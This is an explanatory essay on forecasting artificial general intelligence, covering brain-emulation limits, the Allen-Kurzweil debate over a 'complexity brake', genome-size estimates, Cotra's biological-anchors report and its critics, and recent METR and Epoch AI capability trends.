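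Humphries's second condition may fail, however, for recording from a living brain. He supposes that scientists need to record a large share of the neurons in a human brain while stimulating another large share, and that only light can do this precisely enough. Brain tissue scatters light, which would blur the signals from so many cells. More light would heat the tissue and change the activity scientists wanted to observe, and pushing lenses deeper would destroy neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect physical constraints to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. The best mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain.

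Even if this limit is permanent, it may not prevent researchers from copying a human brain. They could learn the rules by which structure determines behaviour in animals small enough to record completely, then apply those rules to a map of a dead human brain. This would work only if the preserved tissue still contains the details that determine behaviour and the rules also hold for people.

There is some evidence that the facts survive. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and those patients can wake up with their memories and skills, so the brain must store these in something more lasting than its activity. But nobody has shown how to read those memories. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, describes a $100,000 prize for the first true demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain. AGI wouldn't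 require anyone's particular memories, so a copier could get some of them wrong, but would still have to get the strengths of the connections roughly right, and that may mean reading the same microscopic details.

A young zebrafish could provide a good test of whether a dead brain contains enough information to copy. Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons, most of its brain, for about two hours, and in 2025 they were also mapping the same fish's wiring. If a model built from the wiring can predict the recordings, the answer is more likely to be yes. If the model fails, the cause could be that it lacks information about the brain's molecules, which later scans could add. Only repeated failure with the molecules included would seriously suggest that something essential is lost when an animal dies.

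## Forecasts that wait for a theory of intelligence

If AGI has to wait until people understand intelligence, forecasting it means predicting when somebody will have the necessary ideas. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, thought nobody could do this with any precision. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) answered "Sure" to the question of whether people would ever reach human-level AI, and "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." to the question of when.

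He was confident that AI would eventually succeed because scientists have solved many difficult problems, and he saw intelligence as one more. He was vague about when because he thought AI most likely needed fundamental new ideas. He did not think more of the same would be enough, such as computers a thousand times faster, bigger neural networks, or more facts in CYC, a huge hand-written database of common sense.

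McCarthy had given the same range in the early 1970s, and it had not changed after three decades of work on AI. He explained at the time that researchers had not yet identified all the main problems and still needed at least one stroke of genius.

### Why the range can be so wide

Suppose AGI needs one new idea, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody has it. The probability that the idea arrives within t years is

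1 − 0.99ᵗ

This approaches 1 as t grows, so a person who believed the model would be practically certain that the idea will come, but unsure when. The median wait is 69 years. The wait has about a 94 per cent chance of falling within McCarthy's range of five to 500 years, about a 5 per cent chance of being shorter and a 0.7 per cent chance of being longer.

The model's forecast for the remaining wait also stays the same however much time has passed. After thirty years without the idea, the chance of it arriving in the next year is still 1 per cent. McCarthy never offered such a model, but it could explain why he gave the same answer in 2004 as in the 1970s.

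Forecasters don't know the yearly chance of success either, and past failure makes only high values implausible. If the chance had been 10 per cent a year, the probability of no success in the 49 years between the Dartmouth proposal and McCarthy's slides would have been about 0.6 per cent, so a yearly chance that high is hard to believe. But 49 years of failure would be unsurprising if the chance were 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year, and at 0.1 per cent the median wait is nearly 700 years.

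### Paul Allen's complexity brake

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought he could be much more precise than a range of 5 to 500 years. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence combined around 2045, an event he calls the singularity. He based the date on his "law of accelerating returns", his claim that information technologies improve exponentially.

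In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published a reply in MIT Technology Review, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that faster computers would not be enough without smarter programs, and that creating such programs "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

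They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. Wladawsky-Berger (2015), who sides with Allen, quotes their explanation. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, each advance makes the next one harder, because they need more and more specialised knowledge and have to keep revising what they thought they knew.

Allen and Greaves accepted something very close to the accessibility premise. They wrote that the increase in complexity would end one day, because the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical principles. But they still predicted that people would be wondering at the end of this century whether the singularity was near.

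AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks down Allen's argument, which considers three ways to get the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. He thinks all three are unlikely to succeed by 2045. He argues that duplication requires good knowledge of how the brain's parts behave as well as good scans, and that AI research faces the same complexity brake as neuroscience. AI Impacts objects that Allen describes progress only in words, so nobody can tell whether it is too slow to reach a given point by a given date.

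The forecast depends heavily on whether discoveries come faster or slower over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a theory of intelligence is twenty discoveries away and the next one will take two years. If each discovery takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, all twenty will take about 115 years, but if each takes 10 per cent less time, they will take about 18. Allen and Kurzweil could therefore agree about everything researchers had found by 2011 and still make forecasts about a century apart. Neither had measured how fast discoveries about intelligence were coming or how many were left.

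Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. This copying route avoids the need for a general theory of thinking, but the worm whose wiring researchers have known since 1986 supports Allen's point that a scan is not much use without knowledge of the parts.

### Kurzweil's answer

A week after Allen's article, Kurzweil replied in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Allen had written that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and could stop holding. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict where one molecule of a gas will go, but the behaviour of the whole gas is very predictable, and he thought the same was true of individual inventions and the overall progress of technology.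 When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, for example, they switched to transistors.

The comparison works best for quantities that people have measured for decades, such as the price of a calculation. Allen's doubt was about how well people understand the brain, and nobody has a similar record of that.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain was simpler than Allen supposed. Allen had written that evolution had precisely shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing. Kurzweil replied that if every structure and circuit were unique, the brain's design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to describe. But the design is in the genome, which is far smaller than that.

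### From base pairs to bytes

Kurzweil's estimate starts with the length of human DNA. The genome has about three billion base pairs, and each can take one of four values, which takes two bits to record. There are eight bits in a byte, so

3 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 750 million bytes

Much of the genome is repetitive. Kurzweil (2007) says one sequence, Alu, occurs 300,000 times. He concludes that compressing the genome without losing information could reduce it to between 50 and 100 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He has also given figures of 23 million bytes, in *One Half an Argument* (Edge, 2001), and 30 to 100 million, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*.

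Real compression programs do much worse. According to Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?*, the best save only about 25 per cent on a single copy of the genome, unless they can refer to somebody else's genome. That would leave about 560 million bytes. One difficulty is that the repeated sequences have picked up different mutations, so a program can't store one copy and a count.

But some DNA may do nothing, and a designer could leave it out. Dynomight admits that nobody knows how much, but guesses that a person's DNA could shrink by 75 to 98 per cent and still produce the same person, which he puts at 60 to 750 million bytes. His calculation seems to count the two bits per base pair twice. Without the double counting, the same percentages give 30 to 375 million bytes. Kurzweil's figure is in that range, so it may be about right even though compression doesn't shrink the genome that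 much.

Kurzweil's reply to Allen doesn't depend on the compressed figure. He estimates that a brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even the uncompressed genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 connections, so it can't specify each one. It has to specify types of cell and rules for growing and connecting them, which the growing brain applies repeatedly.

Kurzweil compares this to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed picture produced by a very short formula. His favourite example in the brain is the cerebellum, which helps control movement and contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He says a few tens of thousands of bytes in the genome specify its handful of cell types and a module that repeats billions of times with random variation. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* warns against assuming that the cerebrum, which does most of the thinking, is as repetitive.

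So Allen was wrong if he meant that every circuit has its own design, but the complexity brake doesn't depend on that. Fifty million bytes would fill roughly a hundred long novels, and a text of that length can be extremely hard to understand if every page affects what the others mean.

### What the genome estimate leaves out

DNA does nothing without a living cell to read it, and the cell already contains the machinery for turning genes into proteins. The proteins then fold and stick to one another according to the laws of chemistry, which the genome doesn't have to encode. Similarly, a recipe writer can just write "make a white sauce" because the cook already knows how. The genes do specify most of the cell's machinery, so the cell may not add many bytes to the design. But anyone who wants to get from the genome to a working brain has to work out what that chemistry does, and the genome's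 size doesn't measure how much work that takes.

Kurzweil agrees that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone, as Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out. He uses the genome only to estimate the complexity of the brain's design. The biologist PZ Myers rejected even that use. In Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), he complained that Kurzweil had never explained how anyone would do the reverse engineering. Myers expected "a long hard slog" through physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development.

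The estimate also leaves out the environment. A newborn has the whole genome but can't do long division. Kurzweil accepts that experience adds a great deal of information, and answers that AI systems can learn from experience too. They can, but then a forecast has to include the time and data this learning requires.

The most serious omission for a forecast is the time people need to find the design. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem fits in one issue of a journal, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to find it. A large team could perhaps master the fifty million bytes in a few years if somebody handed them over with an explanation of each part. Nobody will do that, so the length of the design is very weak evidence about when people will find it.

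### Kurzweil's dates so far

In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, published by Edge, Kurzweil predicted that computers powerful enough to emulate the human brain would cost $1,000 by 2020, that the software would follow in about 2030, and that the singularity would come between 2040 and 2050. In 2005 he predicted that during the 2020s billions of tiny robots would travel through the brain's blood vessels and scan it from inside, giving researchers the data to model the whole brain. According to the publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade.

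His expectations for neuroscience look far too optimistic in October 2026. No such robots exist, and researchers are still far from mapping or recording a whole mouse brain. Allen's brake describes progress in neuroscience better than Kurzweil's acceleration does. After the worm's wiring was mapped, for example, researchers found that they also needed a map of the chemicals that drift between its cells.

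AI has come much closer to Kurzweil's schedule. Computers that solve research-level mathematics problems would have surprised most people in 2011, and his date for human-level AI is still three years away. If he turns out to be right, it won't be for the reason he gave Allen, which was that insights from the brain would speed up AI. He did acknowledge that much of the field had progressed without them. The basic units of artificial neural networks come from an old and very simplified picture of neurons, but developers didn't need to understand the principles of each brain region to build today's language models.

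Allen's claim that we must understand human cognition before we can build advanced software has also held up poorly, at least for the abilities AI systems have now. Both men assumed that the pace of AI progress would depend heavily on brain science, and so far it hasn't.

### How intelligible is intelligence?

A year before the exchange, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) suggested in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* that disputes like this one are partly about how simple intelligence is, which they call its intelligibility. They count it as high if a few general principles, like those of physics, are enough to produce efficient general intelligence, and as low if only a collection of special-case solutions will do. The definition specifies efficiency because a very simple method can be useless if it needs unlimited computing power.

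They quote McCarthy as someone who thought intelligence was highly intelligible. He once guessed that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the project coming after the breakthroughs. At the other extreme, they place the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who regard the mind as something like a Swiss army knife, with many tools that evolved for particular jobs.

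Salamon and colleagues think that whether science can understand intelligence affects several forecasts. If only a few principles are missing, finding the last one could turn weak systems into strong ones almost overnight, and a superhuman AI might find further principles that people missed. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, each trick takes separate work and no single discovery changes much. They draw six consequences from high intelligibility, but their account of low intelligibility is shorter and doesn't include an opposite for each one.

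| If intelligence is highly intelligible | If it is much less intelligible |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI comes from a conceptual breakthrough | Hardware or special-case tricks accumulate gradually |
| It arrives without much warning | Development is gradual |
| If progress comes through neuroscience, people see why the brain works and build brain-inspired AI before they can emulate a whole brain | Developers copy the brain's rules of thumb, because repeating evolution's search for a brain design would take too much computing |
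| Superhuman AI is much better than people at designing AI algorithms | No separate prediction |
| AI may improve rather suddenly once it passes the human level | Development is gradual |
| People may be able to design AI transparent enough to show that it is safe | AI is a black box, too complicated for proofs or advance control |

### Their evidence

Some of the evidence is mathematical. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which would need unlimited computing power, fits in 100 lines of Python. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described a related program that searches for fast ways to solve a whole class of problems. Its running time is at most about five times the best that anyone could prove possible, plus a fixed delay that is impractically long. Salamon and colleagues conclude that intelligence has some simple structure, but they acknowledge that neither program shows whether a method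 that runs on a real computer would be simple.

The No Free Lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready imply that one learner can do better than another only in a world where some patterns are more common than others. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0101 and has to guess the next one. Half of all possible continuations start with 0 and half with 1, so if every continuation is equally likely, any rule for guessing will be right half the time. Salamon and colleagues infer that if general intelligence exists, the many tasks it can handle must have regularities in common. That explains how a general learner is possible, but the learner might still be complicated.

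They also mention work by Manuel Blum and Stephen Wolfram suggesting that the fastest way to predict some physical processes may be to let them run. If so, no finite intelligence could predict everything. People manage without predicting everything, and an AGI could too.

The rest of the evidence comes from nature and history. Brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. If extra copies of existing structures make an animal smarter, those structures probably do something general. A collection of unrelated tricks wouldn't improve that way. Salamon and colleagues compare such a collection to a telephone directory, where no simple change to the first half will produce the numbers in the second. But the correlation leaves much unexplained, since elephants have bigger brains than people, and good nutrition might improve both a person's brain size and their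 test scores.

Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it evolves fairly easily once animals have simple nervous systems. But nervous systems themselves may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve. People couldn't tell this from Earth's history, because observers exist only on planets where nervous systems did evolve.

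However, something that was easy for evolution to find may still be hard for people to understand, because evolution keeps whatever works, including arrangements that no engineer could follow.

They found mixed evidence in human abilities and culture. People are good at seeing and navigating but poor at long mental sums, which they often do by picturing the numbers. This suggests that special-purpose abilities evolve more easily than general ones, but also that a mind can combine many special-purpose abilities into something like general intelligence. Societies have similarly become more capable through both general inventions, such as the scientific method, and specific ones, such as potato farming.

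The record of AI up to 2010 was mixed too. Salamon and colleagues cite Bayesian networks, a general method for reasoning with probabilities, and PageRank, the trick Google used to rank web pages. They thought the evidence overall weakly favoured high intelligibility, and therefore a relatively abrupt arrival, but called it "extremely preliminary".

### The predictions in 2026

Since there is no agreement that AGI exists, only progress towards it can count for or against the 2010 predictions. Developers so far can't explain most of what a large language model does or prove that it is safe, which clearly matches the transparency prediction for low intelligibility. The prediction for high intelligibility could still come true, because it was only that people *may* be able to do better.

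Progress has been mostly gradual. Each generation of language models since the late 2010s has given the public some idea of what the next would be like. But some abilities have arrived quickly. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, the best AI systems went from solving very few to nearly all in 14 months, and someone who saw only the first score would have had little warning of the last.

The prediction about breakthroughs is harder to judge. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, was a conceptual advance when Google researchers published it in 2017, and it is general enough to work on text, pictures and sound. Most later improvement came from bigger computers, more data and many refinements. McCarthy correctly expected new ideas to matter, but he did not expect bigger networks to matter as well.

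The prediction about neuroscience hasn't been tested, because AI progress didn't mainly come through neuroscience. Language models arrived before anyone could emulate a human brain, as high intelligibility implied, but nobody built them by first understanding why the brain works. The two predictions about superhuman AI can't be tested until a system is better than people in every domain. AI systems already help write software for AI research, but this is poor evidence about what a superhuman designer could do.

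The low-intelligibility prediction that developers would copy the brain's rules of thumb failed. Salamon and colleagues expected this copying if intelligence was messy, because searching for a design, as evolution did, would take too much computing. Developers instead ran an enormous search of a different sort, in which a simple procedure adjusts billions of connection strengths until the network performs well.

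The result has no obvious place on the 2010 paper's scale. A programmer can learn the core of the training method in an afternoon, but nobody can follow the network it produces. Kurzweil makes the same distinction in his genome argument, between a short design and the vastly more complicated brain that grows from it. So "How intelligible is intelligence?" may have different answers for the process that learns and for what it has learned. An intelligible learning process helps people build AI quickly, but to prove that a system is safe, they would need to understand what it has learned.

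### Was training just the easier path?

Developers might have built opaque systems because intelligence has no simple theory, or because a simple theory exists but training was a quicker way to get results. McCarthy allowed for the second possibility in 2004. He wrote that if the logical approach he favoured succeeded, people would have learned how to represent the information a mind needs to achieve its goals, but that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance "without the understanding".

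How strongly the success of training counts against a simple theory of intelligence depends on how likely that success would have been if such a theory existed. Suppose someone initially gives a simple theory a 50 per cent chance of existing. They think training would have had a 95 per cent chance of being ahead of theory by now if no simple theory exists, and an 80 per cent chance if one does, because training is so much easier to fund and improve. Seeing training ahead should lower their probability of a simple theory to about 46 per cent. If they instead think theorists would probably have been ahead by now had a simple theory existed, and lower the 80 per cent to 20, their probability should fall to about 17 per cent.

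The years since 2012, when a trained network first did well on the ImageNet photographs, can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Most of the money and talent went to training, because companies can sell a working system but hardly ever a theory of intelligence. McCarthy was already complaining in 2004 that research aimed at short-term payoff was probably not on any path to human-level AI.

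The earlier period is more informative. For more than half a century after the Dartmouth proposal, computers were too slow for training to get very far, and many capable people looked for the principles of intelligence directly. They found useful pieces, such as the mathematics of prediction, but no theory that anyone could turn into a generally intelligent machine. Their failure makes it unlikely that intelligence has a theory simple enough for a few clever people to work out by thought alone. It is weaker evidence against a theory that depends on better data, because for most of that time nobody could record many neurons at once or examine a machine that could hold a conversation.

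Engineering has often got ahead of theory, even when the theory turned out to be simple. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. He showed that an engine's maximum possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. Just as Carnot had a century of working engines to think about, researchers now have trained networks, which are much easier to examine than brains.

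Those networks also allow a better test of whether intelligence can be understood. If researchers can extract a short list of principles from them and use it to write a capable system by hand, as programmers once wrote Deep Blue, then intelligence is simpler than it looks today. If they keep failing for decades, missing data will no longer explain the failure, because they can inspect every connection.

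## Building capable systems without a theory of intelligence

Training may have advanced faster than theory because people can train a system without knowing why it works. They need a way to tell good performance from bad and enough computing power to search for a system that performs well.

### Search instead of design

Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, without a theory, so producing intelligence can't require one.

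Developers train a neural network by a faster kind of search. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers such as the strengths of its connections. Developers start with random values and choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model learning to predict the next word of a text, the loss can be −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gave the next word, "kettle", a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3. If it had given a probability of 1/2, the loss would be 1.

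A computer then works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L is the average loss over a batch of examples, ∇L(θ) lists how steeply the loss changes with each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Repeating this step over a huge amount of text produces a language model. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks.

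Evolution could only test a mutation by producing an animal that had it, whereas this calculation finds a useful adjustment to every parameter at once. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they start with the products of existing intelligence. Both are reasons to expect training to need much less search than evolution did.

People still choose the network's structure, data and loss, and choosing well can take a lot of ingenuity. But these choices mostly concern how the system learns, and nobody has to write down how it should think about a particular problem, such as a leaking tap.

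The best-known statement of this view in AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of systems that learn by trial, error and reward. Sutton argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that use a lot of computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, statistical programs that did far more computing beat programs that used human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton described similar results in chess, Go and computer vision.

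He thinks researchers keep repeating the mistake because a typical project is short. Over a few years, computing power hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is the easiest way to improve a program. Over a longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and search and learning can use the extra power while hand-written knowledge can't.

Sutton's conclusion is more one-sided than his examples, which support building less human knowledge into AI systems but not leaving it out entirely. Deep Blue won at chess by searching through huge numbers of moves, but it evaluated the resulting positions using rules that chess experts helped write. The vision networks he praises also incorporate the human idea that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

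Sutton also calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to build systems that can discover that complexity for themselves. If he is right, people may never have a theory of those contents, but the lack of one would not delay AGI.

### A forecast from the brain's computing power

If progress in AI depends mostly on computing power, a forecaster can estimate how much AGI needs and when somebody will be able to afford it. The most influential attempt is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra defines TAI, or transformative AI, as AI that would raise the growth of the world economy from about 3 per cent a year to something like 20 or 30 per cent.

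Epoch AI explains that treating computation as the bottleneck lets a forecaster study something measurable. The brain supplies the measurements. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second on average. Counting each signal as one operation gives between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Cotra's central estimate is 10¹⁵. She takes about 32 years, or a billion seconds, as the time a person needs to grow from a baby to peak productivity. A brain therefore gets there with about

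10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

This calculation uses no theory of how the brain thinks, but it still requires a little neuroscience because the result depends on which of the brain's activities count as operations. The result could change if, for example, the chemicals that drift between neurons do much of the brain's computation.

Cotra calls the 10²⁴ figure the lifetime anchor, and she didn't expect it to be enough. When she used it for the sake of argument, she multiplied it by about 1,000, a factor she admits is somewhat arbitrary. AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. OpenAI's GPT-3 read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of the video game StarCraft II. Evolution may also give babies a head start, such as a rough idea of what faces look like. And human technology tends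 to cost far more to make than its natural equivalent, 1,000 to 100,000 times as much in one informal comparison.

Cotra gave more weight to anchors that start with a network about ten times as demanding to run as a brain. Such a network would perform F = 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience, and if it resembled existing networks, it would have about P = 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The cost of training it then depends on how many examples it needs, and on H, the amount of experience in each example. Cotra estimates the number of examples with a formula fitted to existing networks, but assuming one example for each parameter gives totals close to hers. With examples one second long,

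F × H × P = 10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁰ operations

Predicting the next word is a task of roughly this length. If the network instead has to learn something that only shows results after a year, such as how to master a new profession, the total rises to about 10³⁸, because a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds. Cotra called this length of experience her biggest source of uncertainty.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Cotra's probability |
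|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as one brain performs while growing up, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network somewhat more powerful than a brain, learning from examples that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with examples that last a year or more | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same sort of network as for the short horizon, with examples that last hours or days | 30% |
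| Long horizon | The same again, with examples that last months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as every animal brain in our evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor predicts | 10% |

The genome anchor uses the same 750 million bytes as Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's complexity. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network with so few parameters, because they would probably have to learn how genes code for a brain or invent something equally good. She writes that an ordinary network doesn't require much understanding of the brain, so she gave most of her probability to anchors that assume ordinary networks.

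For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10,000 operations a second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, that makes 10⁴¹ operations, which she considers a generous estimate. AlphaStar, which could already beat most people at StarCraft II, used less computation in all its training than she estimates for a single second of evolution.

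To get dates, Cotra projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how much algorithms would improve. These projections gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030. Part of the change came from correcting her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. She had also lowered the threshold for what the AI had to do. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. So not all of the ten-year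 shift is evidence of how fast AI was improving.

### Why passing 10²⁴ settled nothing

Developers have already trained models with more computation than the lifetime anchor, which is the amount a brain performs in 32 years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 20 times the anchor. It estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 500 times the anchor.

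Neither system was generally accepted as AGI, but this doesn't refute the training route, because the 10²⁴ figure leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth. That figure also doesn't specify what the operations have to achieve, so a network could use 10²⁶ of them to predict text without ever practising running a café.

The comparison makes the lifetime anchor less plausible. Even with Cotra's adjustment, the anchor implied about a 50 per cent chance that 10²⁷ operations would be enough for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms then became three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, Grok 4's training was equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms, yet transformative AI had not followed. Cotra had already given this anchor only 5 per cent weight, partly because a company would probably have built such a system by 2020 if it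 needed so little computation.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the approach was misguided because brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no evidence of the amount the other needs. Cotra's own anchors illustrate the problem, since her estimates for evolution and for a growing child differ by a factor of 10¹⁷ even though both produce an adult human mind.

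Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to use a method nobody had yet discovered, and possibly to have important parts that weren't neural networks, in which case estimates of parameters and training examples might not describe it. He compared Cotra's report to the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines between 2010 and 2020. He was also suspicious that the report's median was 30 years away, citing a half-joking rule, which he attributes to Charles Platt, that human-level AI is always forecast to be 30 years away.

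Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, defended the report on different grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He treats the report's estimates as a rough limit on how long AGI will take. If enormous networks would work, AGI should arrive by about the time somebody can afford them, and a cleverer method would only make it arrive sooner.

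This is a good reply to the complaint that the first AGI may use a different method. But the limit holds only if the compute-heavy method would work at all, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving at around the level he expected of GPT-4. Cotra had allowed for this kind of failure by assigning 10 per cent to "none of these", and she thought 25 per cent would also be defensible.

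Both sides have used flight as an analogy. Yudkowsky once argued that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly, and that you need a concept of lift. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imaginary character replies that the deciding factor was an engine's power relative to its weight. Once engines were better than a bird's muscles, inventors could work out the remaining details. The character expects human-level AI within a few years of anyone being able to train a brain-sized network for the length of a human lifetime.

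The history of flight doesn't fully support either of them. In 1903 Samuel Langley's aeroplane, which had a light engine of about 50 horsepower, crashed into the Potomac twice. The Wright brothers flew that December with about 12 horsepower. They had no complete theory of lift, but they had tested some 200 model wings in a home-made wind tunnel and had learned to steer gliders. A powerful engine wasn't enough, and the brothers mostly added careful measurement, which is also how developers have improved neural networks.

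### What went wrong with the dates

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that the strange-looking assumptions in Cotra's forecast held up well. AI improved mainly because companies built bigger data centres, and Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close.

Cotra's big mistake was to expect the efficiency of algorithms to rise by about 30 per cent a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated about 200 per cent. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that matching a well-known network from 2012 took 44 times less computation by 2019, a gain of about 70 per cent a year. She chose a lower figure because researchers can't directly improve the efficiency of training transformative AI when nobody has trained any. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching the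 2012 network had become easy.

"Effective computation" means computation adjusted for better algorithms. Forecasts like Cotra's assumed it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. If AGI needed 10¹² times the effective computation available in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. When John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model in 2025, its median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

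Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 fits current expectations. This agreement doesn't test the model, because those expectations could be wrong. They also usually concern AGI, whereas Cotra forecast an economic explosion. A system could be capable of any office job for years before the world economy grew by 20 per cent a year.

Yudkowsky's record in the retrospective is mixed. No entirely new kind of AI has replaced neural networks so far, but he was right that 2050 was probably too late. His prediction that GPT-3's design would stop improving is hard to judge because developers changed the training. From 2024 they improved results by letting models do more computing before answering and rewarding them for solving problems.

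The retrospective also says that AI systems have ruled out Cotra's short horizon, since they can already complete tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI. This confuses the length of the tasks a system can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience in each training example. Language models learn most of what they know from very short examples, and they can now do work that takes people hours. That is some evidence for the short horizon, though the longer tasks that developers later added to training may account for part of this ability.

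### Measuring the systems themselves

Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the brain, because they can extend trends in what AI systems do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a "50 per cent time horizon". It records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly involving software, and then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR later reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The January table showed the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, but METR corrected its method in March, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic gives a doubling time of roughly four months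 and says that if the trend holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

Models are reaching the limit of what METR can measure. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this measure can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down over the summer of 2026. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and most of METR's tasks have clearer instructions and are easier to mark than ordinary work.

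Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't hit a ceiling in the same way, because it combines many tests of differing difficulty into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model 167. The best score has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by around 15 points a year. But nobody knows what score an AGI would get, so the index is a much better measure of how fast AI is improving than of how far it is from AGI.

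The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, uses METR's horizons instead of Cotra's comparison with the brain to estimate how much effective computation an "Automated Coder" would need. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026 the group said its expected dates had become slightly earlier. This method needs even less neuroscience than Cotra's, but someone still has to decide how long the horizon must be.

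### Researchers who expect the trend to fail

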